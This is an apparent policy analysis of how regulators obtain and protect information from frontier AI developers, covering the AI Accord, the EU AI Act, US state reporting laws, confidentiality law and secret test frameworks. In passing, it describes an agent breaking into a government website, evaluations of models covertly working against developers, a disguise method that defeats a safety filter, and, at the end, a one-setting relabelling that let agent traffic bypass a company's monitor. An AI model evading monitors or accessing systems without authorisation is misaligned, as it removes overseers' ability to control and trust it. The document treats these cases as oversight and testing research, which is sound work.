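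Under the Accord, the auditors and the board committee receive the knowledge that the audits produce. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the agreement names no federal agency to supervise compliance and sets no penalties. It also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. An agency that wants to learn from the audits would have to negotiate separately for the reports.

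The signatories later committed to deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring an auditor and forming the internal team, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for internal controls, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also "aim" to hold the first board review by the January date. OpenAI has already signed agreements with four outside evaluators, which it said support its commitments under the Accord.

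The Accord may have some legal force because its promises are public. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* mentions the argument that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could act against a company that breaks a public promise. The promise would have to be specific enough to show that the company broke it. A missed deadline for hiring an auditor would be easy to prove, but it would be much harder to show that a company's controls were not "robust", the word the Accord uses.

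### How UK AISI lost access to new models

A government may object to a developer cooperating with another country's agency. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cites Politico in attributing the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the administration made the request "because they're American companies" and because it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners.

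Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI, and announced that only certain US organisations could use it. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, who had no legal power to demand access, acknowledged that his institute did not have it.

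Two years earlier, the US institute had planned to give developers feedback jointly with UK AISI. UK AISI's record of finding vulnerabilities had also given developers a good reason to cooperate, but the White House had more influence over them than UK AISI did.

A British law might not have changed the result for Mythos 5.1. Governments usually get power over foreign companies by setting conditions for selling in their market, and Anthropic was not offering the model in Britain. A law would matter more once the company wanted British customers. Until then, the UK government would have to raise the matter with the US government, perhaps by proposing that the two countries test new models at the same time. The stated American concern was securing US systems first, so a joint test in a US facility might address it.

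Testing is less useful when access comes late. If UK AISI receives a model only after the American review, it has less time to find weaknesses before release, and the developer has less time to fix them. UK AISI also loses the chance to compare its results with the Americans' while the findings can still affect the product.

### The European Union's powers

The AI Act gives the Commission two main ways to obtain knowledge about general-purpose models. One is Article 91, which lets the Commission require a provider to hand over the documentation it must keep under the Act and any other information needed to assess whether it is complying. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. These rules protect companies from open-ended searches, but a company that accurately answers a badly framed request has met its legal duty to respond.

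Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, broadly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can require access through an interface for software developers or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The Office must consult the European AI Board, made up of member state representatives, before it starts.

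The Act lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before using either power. Staff can ask about internal testing and safeguards without settling the exact wording of a demand. The provider has a reason to help because it knows a binding request may follow. The Office can use what it learns to write a better request.

A provider that refuses access or supplies incomplete or misleading information faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A company that thought only about money would compare the cost of disclosure with the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If it put the chance of the maximum fine at one in five, it would expect to lose €120 million by hiding the information. This expected loss falls quickly if the Office lacks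 the staff to notice incomplete answers.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that governments are struggling to provide the deep technical expertise and expensive institutions needed to govern AI agents. They add that enforcement is divided between the AI Office and national authorities, and that agents make it less clear which of them is responsible. For example, a company may build an agent on another's model and sell it to a third. If the agent fails, a request to one company would not reach everyone who knows what went wrong.

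European powers are also weaker over models that developers use only internally. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) conclude that the Act probably covers many of these models, because it applies to systems a company puts into service for its own use, but the boundaries are untested. The Act's code of practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, requires a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results when a provider puts the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, officials mainly get a high-level description of the provider's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

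### Reporting laws in US states

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both explicitly address internal use. They impose very similar duties, with a few differences that matter to an agency. The table gives Kwon and Casper's January 2026 comparison of the two laws.

| Duty of large developers | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
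| Report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Assess catastrophic risks from internal use | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter |
| Register with the state | No duty | Before developing or operating a frontier model there, then every two years |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | No equivalent provision |

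New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wants California, New York and Illinois (through SB 315) to adopt similar laws that Congress could then turn into a national standard, according to 高. Anthropic opposes replacing state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong. Uniform rules would save developers work and let agencies compare reports from different states, but any flaw in the shared text would apply everywhere it was adopted.

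The Medicare breach shows that the effect of a reporting law depends on how it defines its terms. If the reporting period had started when OpenAI recorded the breach, a 15-day deadline would have fallen two weeks before the company wrote to Services Australia, and a 72-hour deadline almost four weeks before. But SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developer. An agent that broke into a government website and hurt nobody may well fall outside it. A report under the law would also have gone to officials in California, with no guarantee that anyone would tell Australia.

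Quarterly summaries cover routine internal use as well as accidents, so in principle an agency could see a problem developing. Kwon and Casper point out that the laws require only summaries, without the underlying test data or incident logs, and give officials no independent way to check them. The laws also require developers to assess a model before using it "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A developer could run a powerful model on many internal tasks for months while calling it an experiment.

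SB 53's whistleblower rules could fill some of these gaps. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for reporting concerns and give monthly updates on any investigation. The protection applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw something alarming might not qualify, even though they may know what the official summary left out.

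The penalties are small for companies of this size. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, less than OpenAI said it was spending every two days to search its records for incidents. A developer with a one-in-five chance of being caught would expect to lose at most $200,000 per violation. Bad publicity or the loss of a government contract could cost far more, so the law may work mainly by making concealment embarrassing.

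A state can also go to court. California sued OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, claimed that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Litigation can force a company to produce internal documents that no reporting law covers. But it is slow, and a company being sued has good reason to be careful about what it says when officials ask for informal help.

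### The jurisdiction problem and registration

A regulator may need information from a company to show that it has the power to demand that information. Suppose a law applies to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The regulator can demand a developer's training records only if the model is above the threshold, but it needs those records to show that the model is above it. Kwon and Casper find the problem worst for internal models, which have no users to complain about them and no outside researchers to test them.

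The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. That is far more than any US agency can require now. But officials would have to know which companies to ask. The bill bans releasing a model without complying, but this would not affect a company that never released its model, and that company could break the law for years without officials finding out.

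Registration solves part of the problem. New York's rule will require developers to identify themselves, which will give officials a list of companies they can question. Kwon and Casper note that the list will not show which models those developers run internally or how capable those models are. California has no such list, so its officials have to work out which developers must report to them.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues for registering the models themselves, a proposal she first made with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. A developer would tell the government, in confidence:

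- how much computing power and data it used, and how many parameters the model has
- what kind of data it used and where the data came from
- what tests it has run on the model's behaviour and safety
- what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks

A developer would not have to meet any safety standard, but would face penalties for an incomplete or fraudulent entry. With entries from every leading developer, officials could notice that one company had found a dangerous capability its competitors had not yet tested for, and would then know what to ask those competitors.

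Hadfield would also penalise businesses that bought access to an unregistered model, much as the law penalises employers who hire people without checking their right to work. Customers would then help enforce registration, and an agency could quickly take a dangerous model off the market by suspending its registration. The penalty would also give the agency leverage over foreign developers. It would have little effect on a model with no customers, such as one that a developer uses only for its own research, and Hadfield leaves open whether businesses should have to check registration for purely internal use.

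A registration law therefore needs a separate duty for internal models. It could require developers to register any model above a threshold when training begins, whether or not they plan to release it. Training runs of this size need large data centres, which are hard to hide, so officials could compare the register with public information about who is building or renting them. The comparison could show that an entry was missing, but not what a model can do.

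China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see on apps and websites, require providers to file within ten working days of launching a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise the public. Providers must report the type of algorithm and where it is used, and submit their own assessment of the algorithm's safety. Rules from 2023 extended the duty to public chatbots and other generative AI services.

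Chinese officials can see from the filings which companies run which services, while California's officials have to gather this information themselves. But a filing made after launch comes too late to prevent an early accident, and a self-assessment has the same weakness as the quarterly summaries in the US. A company usually learns something from having to describe its own system. Officials learn more if they can ask further questions and recognise a poor answer. The Chinese system also helps the government control public debate, so another country could copy the register without the criteria for who must file.

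### Which facts to compel and which to negotiate

An agency should first check whether it can precisely define the fact it wants before seeing it. If two lawyers would agree on whether the company had supplied the fact, a legal duty can work. If the answer depends on judgement or a long explanation, the agency will usually learn more from a willing engineer. The agency should then consider what the company loses by answering, because a duty is most useful when the fact can be defined precisely and the company has a strong reason to hide it.

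| What the agency wants to know | Instrument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers and models exist | Law, through registration | Other demands depend on it |
| Serious incidents | Law, with a short deadline | Companies lose by reporting them |
| Results of safety tests | Law for the full results, agreement for the explanation | A summary can leave out the worst results |
| What a safeguard costs | Agreement, then law if the figures look wrong | The answer depends on what the company counts |
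| Why a safeguard failed | Agreement | Each answer raises new questions |
| How engineers notice trouble during training | Agreement, through secondments | Nobody can fully write it down |

If a legislature will grant only one power, it should probably be the power to require incident reports. Voluntary arrangements have already given agencies plenty of models to test, but they did not get the Medicare breach reported promptly. The law should cover unauthorised access to other people's systems even if nobody is hurt, and require the developer to inform the owner as well as the regulator. A duty this broad will produce many trivial reports, so the regulator needs a quick way to sort them.

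An agency with legal powers should still begin with a conversation in most cases. The exceptions are when evidence might disappear, or when people are in danger and the company is slow to respond. Otherwise, the agency can set a deadline for a voluntary answer and send a formal request if the company misses it. It should also use its powers if an answer conflicts with the agency's own test results or with another company's account. Developers will find these steps less hostile if they know about them in advance.

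Companies also need to know what will happen to information they volunteer. If each admission leads to an investigation, they will soon have lawyers review all their answers. A regulator can reduce this risk by having one team work with developers on technical problems and another handle enforcement, with written rules on what the technical team may share with the enforcement team. The technical team should always pass on serious incidents, or a company could avoid penalties by reporting everything to that team.

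Agencies without legal powers have fewer options, but they can write specific commitments into their agreements, such as at least three weeks of testing, and report publicly whether each developer kept them. They can also work with a regulator that does have powers, which is easier when both belong to the same government. UK AISI's experience suggests that an agreement should also cover what happens if a foreign government asks the developer to hold a model back. The developer could at least promise to tell the agency promptly about such a request, and to provide the model as soon as the restriction ends.

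### How much access to ask for

"Access to a model" can mean anything from having an ordinary user account to working alongside the developer's engineers. The agency should decide what it wants to find out before asking for access, because the kind of access it gets determines which questions it can answer.

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Can an ordinary user get past the safeguards? | The model as the public will receive it |
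| How much could the model help an attacker? | A version with its safeguards removed |
| When did a harmful tendency appear, and what caused it? | Checkpoints (copies saved during training) and training data |
| How often do failures happen in practice? | Usage logs and records from monitoring systems |
| Why did the developer accept a known risk? | Internal documents and conversations with staff |

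Testers need both the public version of a model and the version without safeguards. If they have only the public version and it refuses to help with a cyberattack, they cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguard is working. Testing only the version without safeguards shows them what the model can do, but not how well the safeguards protect the public.

OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators allow much deeper access. IT Pro reports that, depending on the evaluation, assessors can receive checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and access to monitoring systems, and can talk to the responsible researchers and engineers. Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators, will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such behaviour. For this work, it gets records of suspicious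 behaviour and of how the company intervened. A public agency could ask for the same access, since OpenAI has shown that it considers it workable. However, OpenAI chose the evaluators and agreed the terms, so an agency should negotiate its own list of questions.

Deeper access creates difficulties for both sides. A leak of model weights would be far more damaging than the loss of a user account, so a developer may reasonably insist that testers work on its premises. The agency needs specialists who can interpret checkpoints and source code, and without them it may spend its limited testing time on material it cannot use. It makes sense for the agency to ask for the shallowest access that can answer its question, along with a right to go deeper if the result is unclear. Similarly, the AI Act lets the AI Office start with documents and evaluate the model if they are insufficient.

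The terms also have to cover changes made to the model after testing. Kwon and Casper give the example of an internal system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March its capabilities may be very different, even though no single change was large enough to require a new report. The European code of practice lists some changes that can require an updated report, such as access to additional tools or more computing power when the model runs, but the provider judges whether a change is material. An agency can agree with the developer at the start on more specific triggers for notification. For example, the developer might have to notify the agency whenever a model gains access to the open internet, or when the total computing power used for further training exceeds 5% of the original amount. The developer should also keep a copy of the exact version that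 the agency tested, so that testers can run the same tests on that version and the current one and see what has changed.

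## Protecting secrets without hiding the agency's work

A developer that lets testers read its source code or incident logs will want to know who else might see them. Competitors could copy its techniques, and details of its security could help thieves steal the model. An agency therefore has to promise confidentiality and be able to keep the promise. But if it keeps everything secret, nobody outside can check whether it ran the right tests or acted on the results.

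### Five reasons for secrecy

Developers and agencies have five main reasons to withhold information. One of them, embarrassment, is never a good reason, and the other four justify withholding information only from certain people.

| Reason | Competitors | The public | Other agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Withhold | Withhold, since competitors can read anything public | Share if they need it and can protect it |
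| Theft of the model | Withhold | Withhold | Share with those that help to defend it |
| Misuse of a dangerous finding | Share what they need to check their own models | Withhold the method until developers have fixed the problem | Share with those that can act on it |
| Retaliation against a source | Withhold the source's identity | Withhold the source's identity | Share the facts without the identity |
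| Embarrassment | Don't withhold | Don't withhold | Don't withhold |

Dangerous findings need the most judgement. If testers discover a way to make one model help with a cyberattack, the same method may work on others, so competing developers need to hear about it long before the public does. Protecting a source can also take more than removing a name, because a detail that only three engineers knew would put all three under suspicion.

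Companies and agencies rarely admit that embarrassment is their reason for secrecy and usually give one of the other reasons instead. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) examine this in systems that make decisions about people, such as software that screens job applicants. They argue that claims of trade secrecy can conceal poor or self-interested choices by public officials as well as companies, so nobody should accept the claims at face value. They suggest looking first at a system's error rates, which can reveal a problem without exposing how the system works. If the errors showed a suspicious pattern, the system's makers would have to justify themselves or disclose more. An AI agency could similarly publish how often each developer's safeguards fail and demand more detail from those with high failure rates.

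### How US law treats business information

Confidential business information is commercial or technical information that a government receives and must keep from competitors and the public. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and also confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from outside the federal government.

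Courts used to call business information confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) concerned reports on plant incidents that a nuclear industry body had given the regulator on condition that they stayed private. A campaign group asked for them. The federal appeals court in Washington held that volunteered information is confidential if its provider would not normally release it to the public. It kept the older, stricter test for information that the government requires.

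The Supreme Court removed most of that distinction in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much money individual shops received through the food stamp programme. The Court held that information can be confidential without proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. It is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same, though the Court did not decide whether the promise is required.

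A developer's internal test results will almost certainly meet this standard if the developer shares them under a confidentiality agreement. The standard can cover embarrassing failures as easily as valuable techniques, because companies normally keep both private. A 2016 amendment to FOIA limits this somewhat by requiring agencies to release information unless they can foresee harm to an interest that an exemption protects. Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts.

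Exemption 4 generally doesn't cover results that the agency produces itself, because the agency did not obtain them from anyone, though the exemption can still protect details that the developer supplied. An agency that wants to publish a safeguard's failure rate should therefore measure the rate itself instead of asking the developer for it.

Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold confidential business information, but the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose it without legal authority. The penalty is up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. Courts have read the Act as covering at least as much as Exemption 4, so an official who thinks the public should see a developer's test results usually cannot just release them. Agencies normally notify a company before releasing its information, and the company can sue to stop them. The easiest solution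 is for the original agreement to list the results that the company allows the agency to publish.

A developer may also claim that its secrets are property, which the government cannot take without paying. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency, the Supreme Court held that such a claim depended on the law in force when the company submitted the data. Disclosing data submitted between 1972 and 1978 could entitle Monsanto to compensation, because the law guaranteed confidentiality during those years. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after a 1978 law allowed disclosure, because it knew the terms when it submitted the data.

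An agency that promises complete secrecy may make it expensive for a later legislature to require disclosure. An agency should instead promise to protect only named categories, such as model weights and source code, and state from the start that it may publish safety results.

### Europe's confidentiality duty and the state laws

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. The duty covers trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it against cyberattacks and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article also allows for inspections, audits and legal proceedings, and refers to exceptions in EU trade secret law, one of which protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

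Under Article 78, a European official can tell a developer fairly precisely how the AI Office will treat its documents. The article is less useful to outsiders who want to know what the Office learned, because it mainly covers what officials must protect. The Office still has to decide what it can say about a model without revealing the provider's secrets.

US state laws require developers to publish documents themselves, which raises the problem in another form. California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also exempts incident reports and the quarterly summaries on internal use from the state's public records law.

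Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, reviewed the drafts of four state bills, including California's, and found two ways that redactions could defeat the bills' purpose. One involves genuine secrets. If a developer invented an efficient safety test that competitors could copy once they knew its basic premise, it could lawfully redact the whole procedure, and readers could not judge whether the test was any good.

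Companies can also over-claim trade secrets. A trade secret can be almost any information that a company keeps secret and that has commercial value because it is secret. Hattingh's examples include system prompts (standing instructions to a model), research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even a developer's pursuit of a certain capability could qualify. Courts often decide whether something is a trade secret only after someone sues, and until then a company can redact anything it can argue is one.

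The drafts offered few ways to challenge a redaction. Under every state's draft except California's, officials could request the full text, but the drafts didn't require them to do so or specify what they should do with it. The Illinois and Michigan bills required an annual outside audit, but Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle disputed trade secret claims.

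He proposes a public-interest exception under which a developer could not redact a trade secret if the public needed the information to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact the passage for another reason, such as national security. Developers would send their redactions to the state attorney general with a justification. If the attorney general disagreed, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public before an updated version came out.

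Hattingh warns that AI developers could come to expect secrecy if the first AI laws never limit their claims to it, which is a good reason to create the exception early. In 2002 a federal appeals court relied on such an expectation when it struck down a law that would have let Massachusetts publish the ingredients of tobacco products. Nobody had explicitly promised Philip Morris secrecy, but the court found that the company could expect it because the law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

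The exception's phrase "reasonably informed" is open to dispute, and an attorney general's office may lack the technical staff to win one. A developer could also avoid a dispute by writing less in its safety documents, since Hattingh would leave it considerable freedom over what they contain. The exception would therefore work best with a specific list of what developers have to report, such as the number of tests, the test conditions and the failure rate.

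### Ways to test without exposing everything

An agency can hold less secret information so that it has less to leak, but each way of doing this makes it harder for testers to understand what they find.

Tiered access gives people only the material they need for their work. A tester who sends prompts to a model doesn't need its weights. Restricting access limits the damage one careless or dishonest person can do, but a tester who notices a strange answer may be unable to see the log needed to explain it. So at least one senior technical person should be able to see everything.

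In a secure room, testers work on computers that cannot copy files to the outside, which protects weights and source code from theft. But they may have to leave their own tools behind, and if the room is on the developer's premises, they also depend on the developer's equipment. They need some assurance that they are testing the model the public will get. For this, the developer can give the agency a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The agency records the hash during testing and compares it with the hash of the released version.

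The US framework for reviewing models before release reportedly relies on high-security environments with detailed access logs. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it also seems to restrict the developer's own staff from using a model during the review. That would reduce the risk from internal use, which most rules barely cover. But engineers who cannot use the model cannot reproduce a tester's finding or test a fix, and the review lasts at most 30 days.

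Non-disclosure agreements bar people from sharing the confidential information they remember after they leave the room. Agencies need these agreements to bring in academics and other outside experts. But experts who sign them cannot ask a colleague about a puzzling result, and other researchers cannot check their work. The agreements should always leave signatories free to report a danger or a crime to the authorities. Otherwise a developer could use them to silence the outsiders who know most about its failures.

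Classified testing lets an agency use the government's secret knowledge of hacking techniques and keep any new ones it finds away from attackers. Only people with security clearances can see the results, which excludes many AI specialists and most foreign ones. If the developer's engineers have no clearance, the agency may be unable to tell them what to fix. The agency can reduce this problem by writing an unclassified description of each weakness before testing ends.

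Some newer methods let an agency test a model without seeing its weights, while the developer never sees the test questions. CAISI has worked on this kind of evaluation with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. One version uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted even from the computer's owner:

1. The agency and the developer agree on a program that will run the test, and both inspect its code.
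2. The chip produces a signed record of exactly which program it has loaded.
3. Each side checks the record, then sends its own material in encrypted form. The developer sends the weights and the agency sends the questions.
4. The program puts the questions to the model and scores the answers inside the enclave.
5. Both sides receive the result they agreed on, such as the percentage of correct answers, and the enclave deletes the rest.

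Keeping the questions secret matters because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass, perhaps without intending to. The main drawback is that testers cannot tell from a score why a model failed. A model that fails 140 of 200 hacking tasks may have lacked the skill, refused to help or run into a fault in the test. The two sides could agree to release a random sample of 20 failed attempts, though the agency would give up the secrecy of those 20 questions. If a tenth of the failures were refusals, the sample would have about an 88% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰).

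An enclave is best for repeating a test the agency already understands. It is a poor way to look for new problems, because testers must decide what to measure before they have seen the model do anything. Both sides must also trust the chip's maker, and researchers have found flaws in secure chips.

### The unpublished US framework

These methods protect a developer's information, but the Trump administration has also kept secret the rules it applies to developers in its voluntary framework for reviewing new models. On 7 August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to four federal bodies, asking for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. It also requested the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where government and industry cooperate on fixing software vulnerabilities.

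Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a sworn statement by one of the group's lawyers, reports that no agency had produced any records by then and that two had not acknowledged the request. The group wanted the records before Congress decided whether to renew the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information that GOLD EAGLE relies on. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's main complaint, that the executive branch is choosing which products companies can release, and to whom, without oversight from Congress or the public.

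The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the letter of 30 October that explained the refusal. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full:

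| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, the 2015 cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order from May, which the government cites on legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to developers naming "trusted partners" | 46 | National security, the 2015 cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

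The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the 28 messages. It says the partners' names come from customer lists that developers submitted in confidence, and companies normally keep such lists private. A hacker could also learn from the names which organisations had early access to a powerful model. The government could still publish the number of partners and the criteria for choosing them.

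Withholding the whole framework is harder to defend. Officials wrote it, so the business exemption doesn't apply, and the government didn't claim it did. The exemption for internal deliberation is meant to let officials debate freely before a decision, and courts have generally refused to let agencies use it to hide rules they already apply. The framework was complete, and officials had already presented it to companies.

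That leaves national security as the most plausible ground. El-Mallawany states that in early August the White House reportedly acknowledged that the framework was not classified. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, a White House spokesperson defended the secrecy anyway, saying the government does not have to share something with everyone just because it is unclassified. By the end of October, the government was relying on an exemption for classified information. US rules have long let officials classify a document after someone requests it, if they meet extra conditions, so the change doesn't prove the claim invalid. But a judge would have good reason to ask when officials classified the framework and why. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claims.

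Even when secrecy is justified, it rarely needs to cover all of a seven-page document. Knowing the level of hacking ability that brings a model under review might help an adversary, so that level could stay classified. Publishing the length of the review, the definition of a developer and the procedure for appeals would be much less dangerous.

Smaller developers have the most practical complaint. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and that the officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the conditions for including a model. Companies that were not present cannot plan releases around rules they have not read. Firms that build open-weight models don't know whether they could submit one, and fear that customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Businesses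 that use or fund AI also have an interest. Rothrock (2026), in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, supported Protect Democracy's case as the founder of a company that makes AI software for lawyers, and Chavez (2026), in *Declaration of Tom Chavez*, did so as an investor in AI start-ups.

Critics who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI both object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger federal rules, said a rulebook that only tech companies can read "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

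### The halt to CAISI's publications

The administration has also restricted what the public can learn from government tests. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that in June 2026 officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had asked CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented Trump's executive order of that month. The White House had also instructed the centre to remove its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The fullest account of the June instruction is the Journal's report, syndicated by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

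These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but later events support them. Transformer also reported the halt and said the centre continued to test models internally. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that the centre was still not publishing and that members of Congress had begun in August to ask why. The administration had finished the framework by then, so implementing the order no longer fully explains the lack of publications.

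There is a reasonable argument for reviewing these assessments before publication, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack. That risk would justify removing certain passages, but the centre could still publish which models it tested, what it tested them for and roughly how they performed.

Unless the government publishes its assessments, outsiders cannot tell whether its tests are good. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, says the public "can’t scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". A benchmark might consist of problems that every recent model can solve, or measure hacking skills that real attackers seldom use. Academic researchers often find such faults in published tests. When a test is secret, only a few officials and the developers can find them, and a developer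 whose model passes has little reason to report them.

### Does secrecy draw out more information?

The best argument for some secrecy, and the one behind *Critical Mass*, is that companies will volunteer less if everything they say becomes public. Coglianese and colleagues found private contact valuable for the same reason. A developer might tell an agency by phone about a near miss that it would never describe in a public document.

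If developers tell an agency less because it publishes more, outside scrutiny can make up for some of the loss by helping the agency use its information better. Suppose an agency working in secret receives 20 reports of problems a year and handles 60% of them, or 12, well. Suppose also that publishing more of its work would expose its mistakes and raise that share to 80%. The agency could then lose up to a quarter of its reports without leaving the public worse off, because 80% of 15 is also 12. Nobody has measured these figures for an AI agency, but an agency could at least track how many problems developers volunteer before and after it changes its publication policy.

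CAISI's experience suggests that developers can tolerate a fair amount of publication. Developers voluntarily gave the centre models to test while it was still issuing public assessments. After the halt, OpenAI urged the administration to preserve the centre's role, according to Hindustan Times. The centre did not publish everything it found, so this does not show that developers would accept publication of every result.

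Keeping the government's own rules secret protects nothing that a developer has confided, and it might make companies less candid. A developer that doesn't know how officials decide which models are dangerous will be wary of telling them about a dangerous capability, especially after the government used an export-control order to take two Anthropic models offline. If the criteria were public, the developer could at least predict what disclosure would lead to.

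### Splitting one test report into three versions

An agency can avoid many disputes if, while writing the report, it decides who needs each finding. In an invented example, testers examine a new model before release. Without safeguards, the model completes 12 of 40 simulated cyberattacks. The finished product blocks 190 of 200 harmful requests (95%), but only 80 (40%) after the testers find a new way to disguise them. The developer improves its filter, which then blocks 184 of the disguised requests (92%). An employee also tells the testers that the company's monitoring was off for three weeks, and system logs confirm it.

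| Finding | Public version | Version for other developers | Government-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack ability | 12 of 40 tasks completed, with a general description of the tasks | Same as the public version | Full records of each attack |
| Weakness in the safeguard | Block rates of 95%, 40% and 92%, without the method | How the disguise works and how to test for it | The exact requests and answers |
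| The repair | The developer changed its filter | The type of change, if the developer agrees to share it | The filter's design |
| Gap in monitoring | Monitoring was off for three weeks | Same as the public version | The relevant logs |
| The employee | No mention | No mention | No mention; two named officials keep the identity separately |

The public version has to include all three block rates. Publishing only the 95% would make the safeguard look much stronger than it was, and leaving out the 92% would be unfair to the developer. The public version should also include the monitoring gap, which may embarrass the company but is over, so attackers can no longer exploit it. Before including it, the agency should check that so many people knew about the gap that the company couldn't identify the employee.

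Other developers receive the disguise method because their own filters may have the same weakness. They don't need the first company's filter design, which is a trade secret. The agency should send the method to all of them on the same day so that none can gain a commercial advantage by hearing first.

Officials outside the testing team should receive the government-only version only if they can act on it. Those who defend government networks might need the attack records, for example, but have no use for the filter's design.

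The public version should also list each omission, the reason for it and the date when the agency will reconsider it. For the disguise method, that date could be 90 days after the other developers receive the method. The developer can have perhaps ten working days before publication to check the public text for trade secrets, but should not be able to veto a result. If it objects to a passage, the agency can publish the rest on time and note the dispute.

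## Finding people who can understand and carry the knowledge

Even a well-drafted test report needs a reader who can notice what it leaves out. In March 2026 an evaluator from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The monitor covered only traffic that the software labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting gave an agent's traffic a different label, which let it bypass the monitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An accurate written description of the monitor might not have mentioned the label, and an official who read it would have had no reason to ask about it.

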